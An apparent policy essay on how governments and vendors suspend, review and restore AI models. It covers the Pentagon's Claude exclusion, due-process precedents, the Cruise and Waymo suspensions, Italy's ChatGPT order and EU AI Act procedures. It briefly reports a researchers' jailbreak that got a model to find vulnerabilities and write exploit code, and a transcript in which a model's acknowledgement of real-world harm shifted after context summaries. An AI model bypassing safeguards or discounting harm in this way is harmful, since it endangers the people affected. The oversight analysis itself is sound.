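If the vendor appeals, a reviewer may need to repeat the investigation months later. By then the vendor may have retired the model version, the deployer may have edited its instructions and the website involved may have changed. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour. Whoever suspends a model should disconnect it without deleting it, then preserve:

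- the exact weights, or a guarantee that the vendor will keep them available, with an identifier that shows nobody has replaced them;
- the settings, including those that control how much the model's output varies between runs;
- all the instructions, whether they came from the vendor, the deployer or a user;
- the complete transcript, with the time and result of every tool call;
- the surrounding software, permissions and safeguards as they were at the time;
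- copies of the webpages, files and messages that the model read;
- every later test and rerun, including clean ones, with the rules for grading them.

The transcript should include any summaries the software made of the model's earlier work. Long tasks often exceed what a model can process at once, so the software condenses the earlier part. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's willingness to acknowledge real-world harm was near zero before the second summary and jumped to about 40 percent after it. A reviewer who had only the original messages could not reconstruct what the model was working from at that point.

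Reruns may still differ because models' outputs usually vary. The original transcript is therefore the evidence of what happened, and the preserved system can be used to test why. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it. An agency usually cannot publish a classified log, but it can give a sealed copy to the appeal body. It should keep everything until the time for appeal has passed or the last appeal has ended.

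## Who besides the vendor may be heard?

When an agency withdraws a model, the vendor loses sales and the deployers lose a tool their work may depend on. Deployers often know best how the model behaved in their own systems and how its removal would affect their work. Yet no one is required to consult most of them beforehand, and the Claude exclusion left them little time and few ways to object.

### Six months for some, no notice for others

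President Trump's government-wide ban gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months, but many civilian agencies acted at once. According to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling its Claude accounts, and on March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would normally want to do before switching a tool off.

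The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform. On April 3, 35 days later, GSA announced that it was restoring them, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). Judge Lin's temporary injunction had just taken effect. The agencies that relied on the platform got Claude back because Anthropic had sued.

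The Pentagon planned a slower removal. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove the technology in a March 6 memo. Contractors had to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work by then. Officials were to start with systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defense, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

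Davies issued a second, almost identical memorandum on April 2, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found one important difference: she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The injunction also took effect on April 2, which may explain the new wording.

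Much of the extra time never reached the contractors. The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21. On July 9 its research laboratory wrote to contractors, telling them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them all by September 1. It wanted the final four weeks for paperwork. A contractor that first learned of the order from this notice had 54 of the 180 days to comply, although some had received earlier notices.

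The order also reached companies without Pentagon contracts. In April, the defense manufacturer General Atomics told its suppliers to review their orders and comply (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026).

### How far the ban reached into contractors' work

Claude was easiest to replace where employees used it as a separate chatbot, and much harder to replace where contractors had built it into their products or used it to write them. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that a company often cannot tell which lines of its software Claude helped to write, and that even when it can, it cannot cleanly remove them. Some companies also used Claude to test whether their products met the government's own security requirements. TechNet and the other associations estimated that replacing Claude would take some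 members at least six months. They supported Anthropic and gave no figures for individual companies, so the estimate is hard to check, but the problem of tracing code is plausible.

Contractors also had to work out which uses the Pentagon had banned, because its two designations covered different things. Suppose an engineer at a defense company uses Claude Code, under an ordinary commercial license, to write software for a military command system. The government conceded in Lin's court that the section 3252 designation did not prohibit this, since Anthropic was not a subcontractor on the project. That designation also did not affect the defense company's civilian work.

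The section 4713 designation covers a wider range of Pentagon purchases. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the matching contract clause bans using an excluded vendor's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if the government never receives them. On an aggressive reading, that would include the engineer's use of Claude Code. The D.C. Circuit upheld this designation, so the broader and vaguer ban remains.

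Lawyers disagreed on whether the government had issued the kind of order the clause refers to. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) treated the section 4713 letter as such an order. On that view, contractors had to make a reasonable inquiry, report any use of Claude within three business days of finding it, and send a plan for handling it within ten. But Wiley wrote in April that the government had issued no exclusion order under the act. A cautious contractor would probably have reported anyway, because a false or late certification can hurt it more than an unnecessary one. In July, Mayer Brown (2026) was still advising contractors to read each certification request line by line before signing.

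### Waivers, extra time and the right to sue

The contract clause lets a contractor request a waiver for a particular program. Davies's memorandum prohibited waivers and made her the only official who could grant a temporary exemption. The work had to be critical to a national security mission and have no viable alternative. The part of the Pentagon that wanted the exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, so a contractor had to persuade its customer to apply. A contractor that needed a few more months to rebuild a product safely did not qualify on that basis if another model could do the job.

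A contractor may be able to recover some of its costs. Mayer Brown suggested that the expense and delay of replacing Claude could justify an "equitable adjustment", a change to the contract's price or schedule. But the contractor can't use a request for an adjustment to argue that the ban was unnecessary.

Civilian agencies follow different rules when the problem is their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" uses, such as those that largely determine whether somebody receives a public benefit. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing, monitoring and human oversight, and required them to safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would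 unacceptably obstruct critical work. This is a better test than Davies's because the official can consider what the public would lose. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

M-25-21 also directs agencies to seek public feedback and to let people appeal harmful decisions made with AI. But the appeal covers only the decision about the person, so someone who benefits from a system cannot use it to object to a shutdown. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements an executive order on political bias in language models. It requires a way for users to report biased outputs but gives them no similar way to defend a model. Under the executive order, a vendor that breaches its contract gets a reasonable period to fix the problem before the agency terminates the contract and charges the vendor for removing the model.

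Deployers could also try suing. To have standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, they must show that the government's action caused them a concrete injury and that a court could remedy it. A contractor that spent six months rebuilding software could probably do so. But Hickey notes that the right to challenge a section 4713 exclusion belongs to a party that was notified of it. It is unclear whether a contractor qualifies when an official tells it to remove another company's product.

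The deployers' arguments reached the D.C. Circuit mainly through amicus briefs, which outsiders file to inform a court. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that the judges accepted briefs from the trade associations, former military leaders, and Catholic theologians, but refused a one-page brief from an individual. Filing a brief does not make someone a party, so the trade associations could not continue the case if Anthropic settled or gave up.

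### The nursing home residents

Standing lets someone challenge a decision in court, but it does not mean the government should have heard them before deciding. The Supreme Court considered the right to a prior hearing in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980).

Town Court was a 198-bed nursing home in Philadelphia. In 1977 federal officials decided that it no longer met the required standards, so it would stop receiving public payments for its residents' care. Six residents sued alongside the home. They argued that a forced move could seriously harm them, so they were entitled to a hearing on whether the home had failed to meet the standards. A federal appeals court agreed, but found that the home itself had no right to a hearing beforehand.

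Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, reversed that decision. The law gave residents a right to choose among qualified homes, but no right to stay in an unqualified one at public expense. The government had acted directly against the home. The residents kept their full benefits, which they could use elsewhere, and suffered only indirectly, much as a convicted person's family suffers from the sentence but has no constitutional right to take part in the trial. Stevens accepted that a move might harm the residents, but the size of the harm did not matter because the government had not taken away anything that legally belonged to them.

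Justice Brennan dissented. Federal rules allowed a home to transfer residents only for certain reasons, and he thought this gave them a legitimate expectation of staying. Stevens answered that those rules limited the home, not the government.

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but found the distinction between direct and indirect loss too simple. He relied partly on the home's strong incentive to fight the decision, because that incentive would protect the residents too. He also thought that large groups can often defend themselves through politics, so they need individual hearings less.

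### A hospital, a contractor and a user

If a regulator withdraws its approval of a model that a private hospital uses to summarize patient records, the hospital probably has no constitutional right to a hearing under *O'Bannon*, because it may still use any approved model. Its patients have an even weaker claim, although they could be the ones who suffer if doctors lose the summaries overnight. But if the regulator accuses the hospital of careless use and suspends the hospital's own permission, the hospital has a much better claim because the loss is direct.

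The contractor is harder to classify. If the Pentagon stops buying Claude and the contractor loses a convenient supplier, the loss is indirect. An order to remove Claude from the contractor's own product affects it more directly, but the order mainly changes a contract, and contract law already provides a remedy. If an official decided that relying on Claude made the contractor unfit for future awards, which A&O Shearman lists among the actions that section 4713 allows, the government would be judging the contractor itself. A formal finding of that kind could support the stigma-plus claim that excluded vendors use.

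An individual's rights can depend on how a program is organized. A disabled woman might communicate through an AI model that a public health program pays for, and either of two decisions could make her lose access to it equally quickly. If officials decide that she no longer qualifies for help, they are taking away her benefit, and cases such as *Goldberg v. Kelly* suggest that she should be heard first. If they remove the model from the list of products that anyone may buy with the benefit, she resembles the residents of Town Court, who had no constitutional right to a hearing.

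These results are defensible if the question is whether the model is faulty. A thousand users could not each have a hearing on that question, and most would have nothing to add about the weights. Ignoring users is harder to defend when the question is how quickly to remove the model, because each deployer knows something relevant that the agency and the vendor may not.

Blackmun's argument about incentives is also weaker for AI. A nursing home cannot easily replace its building, so it will fight to stay open. A vendor may be happy to retire an old model version and sell its customers a newer one, even if a hospital has spent a year testing the old version. Anthropic did fight for Claude, but it was defending its whole business with the government.

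### When the vendor cuts off the deployer

Vendors can withdraw access too. In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut most direct access to its models for Windsurf, a company that makes a programming tool. Windsurf's customers had even less say than the company, whose chief executive said it had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

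A deployer's rights in this situation come mainly from its contract. The standard terms that three major providers published in 2025 differed considerably:

| | Google Cloud | Anthropic, commercial customers | OpenAI, individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Breach of the acceptable use policy, or a threat to the service | Suspected breach of usage rules, a threat to the service, or legal problems | Breach of terms or policies, legal requirements, or a risk of harm |
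| Warning | 24 hours to correct a policy breach, but none in urgent cases | "Reasonable efforts" to give written notice, not necessarily in advance | None promised on these grounds |
| Way back | Google lifts the suspension once the problem is resolved | Access resumes as soon as reasonably possible after the cause is cured | Appeal to the company's support team |

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's terms for individuals cover a different kind of customer, and large organizations often negotiate their own terms. Google's terms were the most generous on notice. Google also promised to explain an urgent suspension if the customer asked, unless the law prevented it. Anthropic disclaimed liability for losses caused by a suspension. None of the three companies promised outside review of a suspension, although a customer could still sue for breach of contract.

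Government deployers can be better protected because the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. A vendor bound by it could not simply cut off an agency's access during an argument over payment.

Customers normally cannot claim due process against a private company, because due process binds only governments. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a privately owned electricity company cut off a Pennsylvania woman's power for nonpayment, and she argued that she was entitled to notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the company's decision was private, even though the company was heavily regulated and had something close to a local monopoly. Four years later, in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft*, the Court required a similar utility to tell customers how to dispute a bill before disconnecting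 them, because the city owned it.

Private companies are subject to constitutional limits in a few situations, such as when the government compels the decision or acts jointly with the company. If officials ordered a vendor to disconnect a particular hospital, the hospital could challenge the government's role. But a vendor that enforces its own usage policy is in the same position as the electricity company, however much its customers depend on it.

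### Does the model have a claim of its own?

Everyone discussed so far is a person or an organization. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what US law should do if some future AI system deserves to be treated as a person. They are answering critics such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who worry that giving AI rights would make it harder to turn off a dangerous system.

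Alexander and Simon reply that a system could have a right to continue existing and still be subject to an off-switch. Their argument depends on the difference between suspending a system and deleting it. A suspended system can resume where it stopped if its weights and current state are preserved. Suspension would therefore restrict its liberty, which the law already allows for people in quarantine or involuntary psychiatric care, as long as they receive a fair procedure.

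Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted monitoring system that is not a person could temporarily disable a dangerous AI. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore it. Because the suspended AI could not speak for itself, an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it. The board would review the case at regular intervals, and the government would have to justify each extension, perhaps by showing that no new safety technique could fix the problem. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion.

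They do not claim these rights for today's language models. A system would first have to meet demanding criteria, which might include consciousness, moral responsibility and an identity that persists over time. The last criterion is especially hard to meet for a model that runs as many short-lived copies at once, since it is unclear which copy would hold the right. Even if a model qualified, most decisions discussed here would not threaten its existence. For example, canceling an agent's database key leaves the weights intact and the other copies running.

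The opposing view is that only people and organizations have procedural interests at present. American law supports this view. No US court has extended due process to an AI model, and Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars its public bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. A practical argument against hearing the model is that the vendor can already contest the evidence, so making the model a party might only give the vendor a second chance to argue its case.

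This view is more convincing for current models. Nobody has identified a loss that a model suffers when an agency cancels its access, whereas the losses to vendors, deployers and patients are real. An investigator may still question the model, but its answers are evidence and do not make it a party. If the view turns out to be wrong, deletion is the step nobody could reverse. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly for the models' own sake. An agency already needs the weights preserved until the last appeal ends.

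## How have regulators suspended and restored other AI systems?

The Pentagon, acting as a customer, excluded Claude, but Anthropic could still sell the same model to private buyers. A regulator can stop a company from offering a product to the public. California has done this with driverless cars and Italy with chatbots, and the European Union now has rules for doing it with the models themselves. In all three places, officials can act first and hear the company afterwards.

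### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, ran into her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Twenty-two days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for commercial driverless service, with immediate effect. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds. The first was that the cars were unsafe, because pulling over had put the woman at risk of further injury. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video that Cruise showed officials on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again.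 The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. It relied on the same omission in a companion order that suspended Cruise's driverless testing.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the alleged omission. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose it by playing the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept the DMV from seeing the video properly. Nobody from Cruise then told the DMV about the dragging. The lawyers did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators, although they found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved the DMV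 hadn't noticed.

This account is limited because the companies paid for it, the lawyers did not interview the regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV saw. Cruise later admitted giving the federal vehicle safety regulator a false report to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission concerned a different agency, so it doesn't settle what happened in the DMV meeting, but it makes the innocent explanation harder to accept. The DMV's complaint was serious even if Cruise didn't intend to mislead it, because a regulator can't judge the danger if it sees only part of an accident.

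Exponent, an engineering firm whose analysis Cruise released with the lawyers' report, found that the car's software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made it look for another place to stop. Other cars with the same software could presumably have made the same mistake, so it was reasonable to act against the fleet.

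Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV then had to hold within 21 days. The suspension stayed in force in the meantime. To return, Cruise had to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the agency gave Cruise the necessary steps, but it does not list them. The suspension had no set time limit. Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver, so it could gather evidence for its return.

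Cruise never got its driverless permits back, even after much of its senior leadership left. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business (Fortune, 2024). By then the suspension had lasted almost 14 months and had in effect become permanent without a final decision. The suspension was probably not the only reason GM stopped the funding, since KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* describes a business that was already losing a great deal of money.

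Another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, dealt with the alleged omission more slowly. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), dated December 1, ordered Cruise to appear on February 6 and explain why the commission should not sanction it. Cruise settled for $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The commission could wait because it was punishing past conduct, while the DMV had to decide whether cars should be on the road that night. Still, the DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, which was probably long enough to send Cruise the proposed grounds and consider a short reply.

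### Smaller restrictions, and Waymo

Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily in August 2023, after the company's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck. The new rules let the department reduce the number of cars or their hours, keep them off certain kinds of road, or require a person in the vehicle.

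The rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* set out two routes to suspension. Ordinarily the department gives 30 days' written notice, and a manufacturer that asks within ten days gets a hearing before the order takes effect. But the department can act immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard" or the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, among other reasons. The hearing then follows the suspension, on the same timetable that Cruise had.

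The two routes overlap. Misleading information is also a ground for the 30-day procedure, as is an "unreasonable risk" of injury, which officials could often describe as an imminent hazard. The DMV can therefore choose how much warning to give in many cases. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or one of its employees, so the agency that issued the order also hears the first appeal.

Some of the rules are generous to manufacturers. The department "shall lift" a restriction, even a revocation, once it is satisfied that the company has corrected the problem. An immediate suspension over an open safety recall covers only the recalled vehicles. The manufacturer must also tell the owners of affected vehicles what has happened and why, whereas many of Claude's users were told less.

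The rules on evidence have a gap. A car must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years. This automatic requirement does not cover the seconds after a collision, which were the subject of the Cruise dispute, although the DMV can request other records.

Seven months after adopting the rules, the department used them against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state but let them continue on city streets. The restriction applied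 to both the company's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The DMV had a good case for urgency because the problem had come back despite Waymo's earlier changes. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on May 18. The company stopped its freeway rides that month, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

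Waymo replied that the freeway closure incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It has also claimed 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is relevant to whether robotaxis should exist, but it does not answer the DMV's point, because a car can be much safer than a person on average and still fail to recognize a road crew. The restriction addresses that failure fairly precisely by removing freeways from the service and leaving the rest unchanged.

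Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, which the order did not require. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of November 18 the ban was still in force, and the DMV had given no timetable for lifting it and had not said publicly how reliable the cars must be.

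In an earlier case, the DMV let Pony.ai return after withdrawing its permit. One of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, and the DMV quickly withdrew the permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rounding error that had shut down the driving system, according to the California Assembly's paper. Pony.ai fixed the code, and by late 2022 the DMV had let it return with a safety driver on board. It helped that the cause was a specific error that people could find and correct. The DMV suspended the permit again over a problem with the company's test drivers, then reinstated it.

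### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority cited the leak, but it also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.

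The authority's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases. Such an order lapses unless the full board ratifies it. OpenAI could challenge the order in court and had 20 days to report what it was doing about the concerns. OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost immediately.

On April 11 the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them with a deadline of April 30. OpenAI had to:

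- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, including for training;
- let people object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
- offer a way to correct false information about a person, or delete it if correction was technically impossible;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users in Italy to confirm their age.

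The authority gave OpenAI until the end of September to introduce a proper age verification system. ChatGPT returned 29 days after the order, on April 28.

The authority continued investigating after service resumed, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for conduct that preceded the suspension. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the authority's findings may not be final.

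The authority has used urgent orders against other chatbots. In February 2023 it blocked Replika, a companion app, from processing Italian users' data because of risks to children. On January 28, 2025, it asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and the authority blocked them on January 30. The companies had at least received questions first, and their denial of jurisdiction gave the authority little reason to keep waiting. That denial also makes it harder to get the order lifted, because the companies first have to accept that the rules apply.

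### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate procedures for AI systems, such as hiring tools, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 79 covers systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a national regulator finds that such a system breaks the Act, it orders the responsible company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it from the organizations using it, within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the regulator can impose a provisional ban in its own country.

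The regulator must then notify the European Commission and the other member states, and include the company's arguments. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate action too. This is a form of reciprocity. American agencies also copy one another's decisions, but without a period for objections.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a model's provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission may talk to the provider before asking for any of these measures, and it can make the provider's promises binding.

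The company's right to be heard comes from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an older product safety law. The AI Act applies this article to AI systems through Article 79 and to model providers through Article 94. The authority must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. Before acting, it must also give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless urgency makes this impossible. This exception is broad because the urgency can concern health, safety or other public interests that the law protects. An authority that uses it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

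The EU authority's duty to offer a hearing and reconsider its decision is valuable. California's rules also promise a quick hearing, but only if the manufacturer requests one.

All these articles have applied since August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so regulators have fewer duties to enforce under Article 79 for now. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, already apply. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European version of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would probably fall outside it.

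### Comparing the cases

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Car dragged a pedestrian | Cars entered a freeway closure, and one tried to pass police | Data leak and wider privacy concerns |
| Main evidence | Video of the crash, and Cruise's failure to mention part of it | Repeated incidents since May | The leak, and OpenAI's own privacy terms |
| Warning | Meetings about the crash | Restrictions after the May incidents | No hearing before the order |
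| Who decided | DMV | DMV | Authority's president, subject to the board |
| Challenge | DMV hearing within 21 days of a request | The same | Court |
| Condition for return | Correct the deficiencies | Show that corrections work | Published list of steps |
| Trigger to loss of access | 22 days | 6 days | 10 days |
| Loss to return | Never returned | Still barred on November 18 | 29 days |

ChatGPT had the most specific published list of conditions and the quickest return, but the list may not be the main reason it returned so quickly. OpenAI could meet most of the conditions by adding notices, forms and a question about age. Cruise had to show that its cars would behave safely after a crash and that officials could believe what it told them, so a detailed list would have helped it much less.

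Publication also let outsiders check whether OpenAI had done what the authority asked. Nobody outside the DMV and Cruise could check the steps that the department left out of its public statement. However, the Italian conditions were easier to satisfy than the authority's original concern, which was that ChatGPT said false things about people. OpenAI had to give those people a remedy, but it did not have to show that the model had become more accurate.

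Regulators usually used emergency procedures. The DMV did so against Cruise and Waymo, and the Italian authority did so against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, although both agencies also had slower procedures. These five cases are not a fair sample, because sudden bans attract more attention than a letter giving 30 days' notice. Slower cases may also go uncounted because they end in a voluntary fix rather than an order, as Cruise's did in August 2023.

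The five emergencies also differed in urgency. Waymo's cars were driving into places where people were working on foot. In Italy, OpenAI had already fixed the leak, and most of the authority's other concerns had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. Allowing ten days for a written response would have risked much less harm in Italy than on a freeway.

These cases are easier than many that involve a general-purpose model. Waymo operates its own cars and can change the software on all of them, and the DMV can bar them from freeways because the term is clear. Many deployers may use the same version of a general-purpose model with different instructions and tools. The closest equivalent to a freeway ban would be a limit on what the model may do, such as letting it read files but not submit forms to outside websites. Each deployer would have to enforce that limit in its own system.

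Regulators also have better data about self-driving cars than about AI models. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly's paper, and the new rules require quarterly reports on mileage and system failures. The DMV can therefore work out how often something goes wrong. An agency that learns of three incidents involving an AI model often can't, because it doesn't know whether the model performed a thousand tasks or a billion.

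ChatGPT was a hosted service, so OpenAI could quickly block access from a whole country. It could not have cut off copies running on a customer's isolated network or weights that people had already downloaded. Most Italians who lost ChatGPT for a month could wait or use something else, but if the Commission recalled a model under Article 93, every hospital or company that had built a product on it might have to replace it at once. Article 94 gives the model's provider the right to be heard but does not mention those hospitals and companies.

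## What should restore a model's access?

Italy published a list of steps for OpenAI to bring ChatGPT back, while California publicly told Cruise only to correct its deficiencies. An agency that withdraws a model also has to decide what to require before restoring access. The vendor might argue that enough time has passed without another incident, that it has corrected the cause, or that the agency was wrong to remove the model. Each argument needs different evidence, and a vendor that proves the agency was wrong should not have to repair anything.

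### Time, repair and error

Clearance judges count elapsed time in a person's favor because people can reform. But a model whose weights stay fixed will produce the same range of outputs for a given input next year as it does today. A suspended model also does no work, so a year without incidents may show only that it was off.

If the same version is still running elsewhere, its record there can be useful, but the agency should judge that record by the number of comparable tasks rather than the number of months. A hundred thousand tasks without a problem in one week are better evidence than a year in which the model hardly ran. An old version can even become riskier over time, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

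A person who loses a security clearance must wait at least a year to reapply. A similar rule for models would be pointless if a model lost access because of a bad prompt that the deployer could rewrite in an afternoon. A waiting period makes more sense for the vendor, whose managers and monitoring can improve in that time.

Correcting the cause of a removal is therefore usually a better reason to restore access than the passage of time, but this assumes there was a fault to correct. Suppose an agency removes a model for copying restricted files, then learns that a nightly backup job copied them. The vendor has nothing to fix, so requiring proof of repair would keep the model out forever. The contractor rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) allow for such cases by letting an official shorten a debarment because of newly discovered evidence, or because a court reversed the conviction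 behind it, even if the company has not reformed.

After reversing a mistaken revocation, the agency can still take the steps it would take with any model returning after a break, such as installing security updates and issuing new keys. If it has found a different fault in the meantime, it should open a new case and notify the vendor.

A finding can be true even if the procedure behind it was flawed. Hesai showed that the Pentagon should have heard from it first, but the court left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Similarly, a model that an agency removed without notice might have a real fault. It can be reasonable to keep the model off while the agency hears from the vendor, but only for a short, fixed period, because otherwise the agency benefits from its own mistake.

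### Present responsibility

Contractor debarment has a more developed standard for return than most of the other systems. The FAR allows debarment only to protect the government, not to punish, so the official has to decide whether the company is responsible enough to deal with now. Lawyers call this "present responsibility", a term with no official definition. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a commenter asked for one during the latest revision of the rules, and the agencies declined.

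Instead, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-1 General* gives officials 17 factors to consider, none of them decisive. They include whether the company reported the problem promptly, investigated it fully, shared the results, disciplined the people responsible and introduced better controls. Another is whether the company has had "adequate time to eliminate the circumstances" that led to the problem. Time matters here because it gives the company a chance to correct those circumstances.

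An official who wants to extend a company's debarment needs a reason beyond the facts that originally justified it.

The official can also settle the case through an administrative agreement instead of excluding the contractor, because the FAR never requires exclusion, even when grounds exist (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The contractor typically keeps or regains its eligibility in return for stronger controls, regular reports and sometimes an outside monitor. The official must post the agreement in a government database within three working days, leaving out any information that is exempt from disclosure.

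The idea fits an AI vendor better than it fits a model, because most of the 17 factors concern management, and a well-run company can still release a faulty model. An agency should therefore ask separately whether it can trust the vendor's reports and whether this version of the model is fit for this access.

### The return of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic regained permission to offer two models after making commitments to the US government. The settlement worked similarly to an administrative agreement under the FAR, though it wasn't one because the case involved export controls.

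Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report from Amazon researchers. They had found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak") that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely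 strong.

The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On June 26 it allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees but kept Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number of approved companies and agencies at more than 100. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

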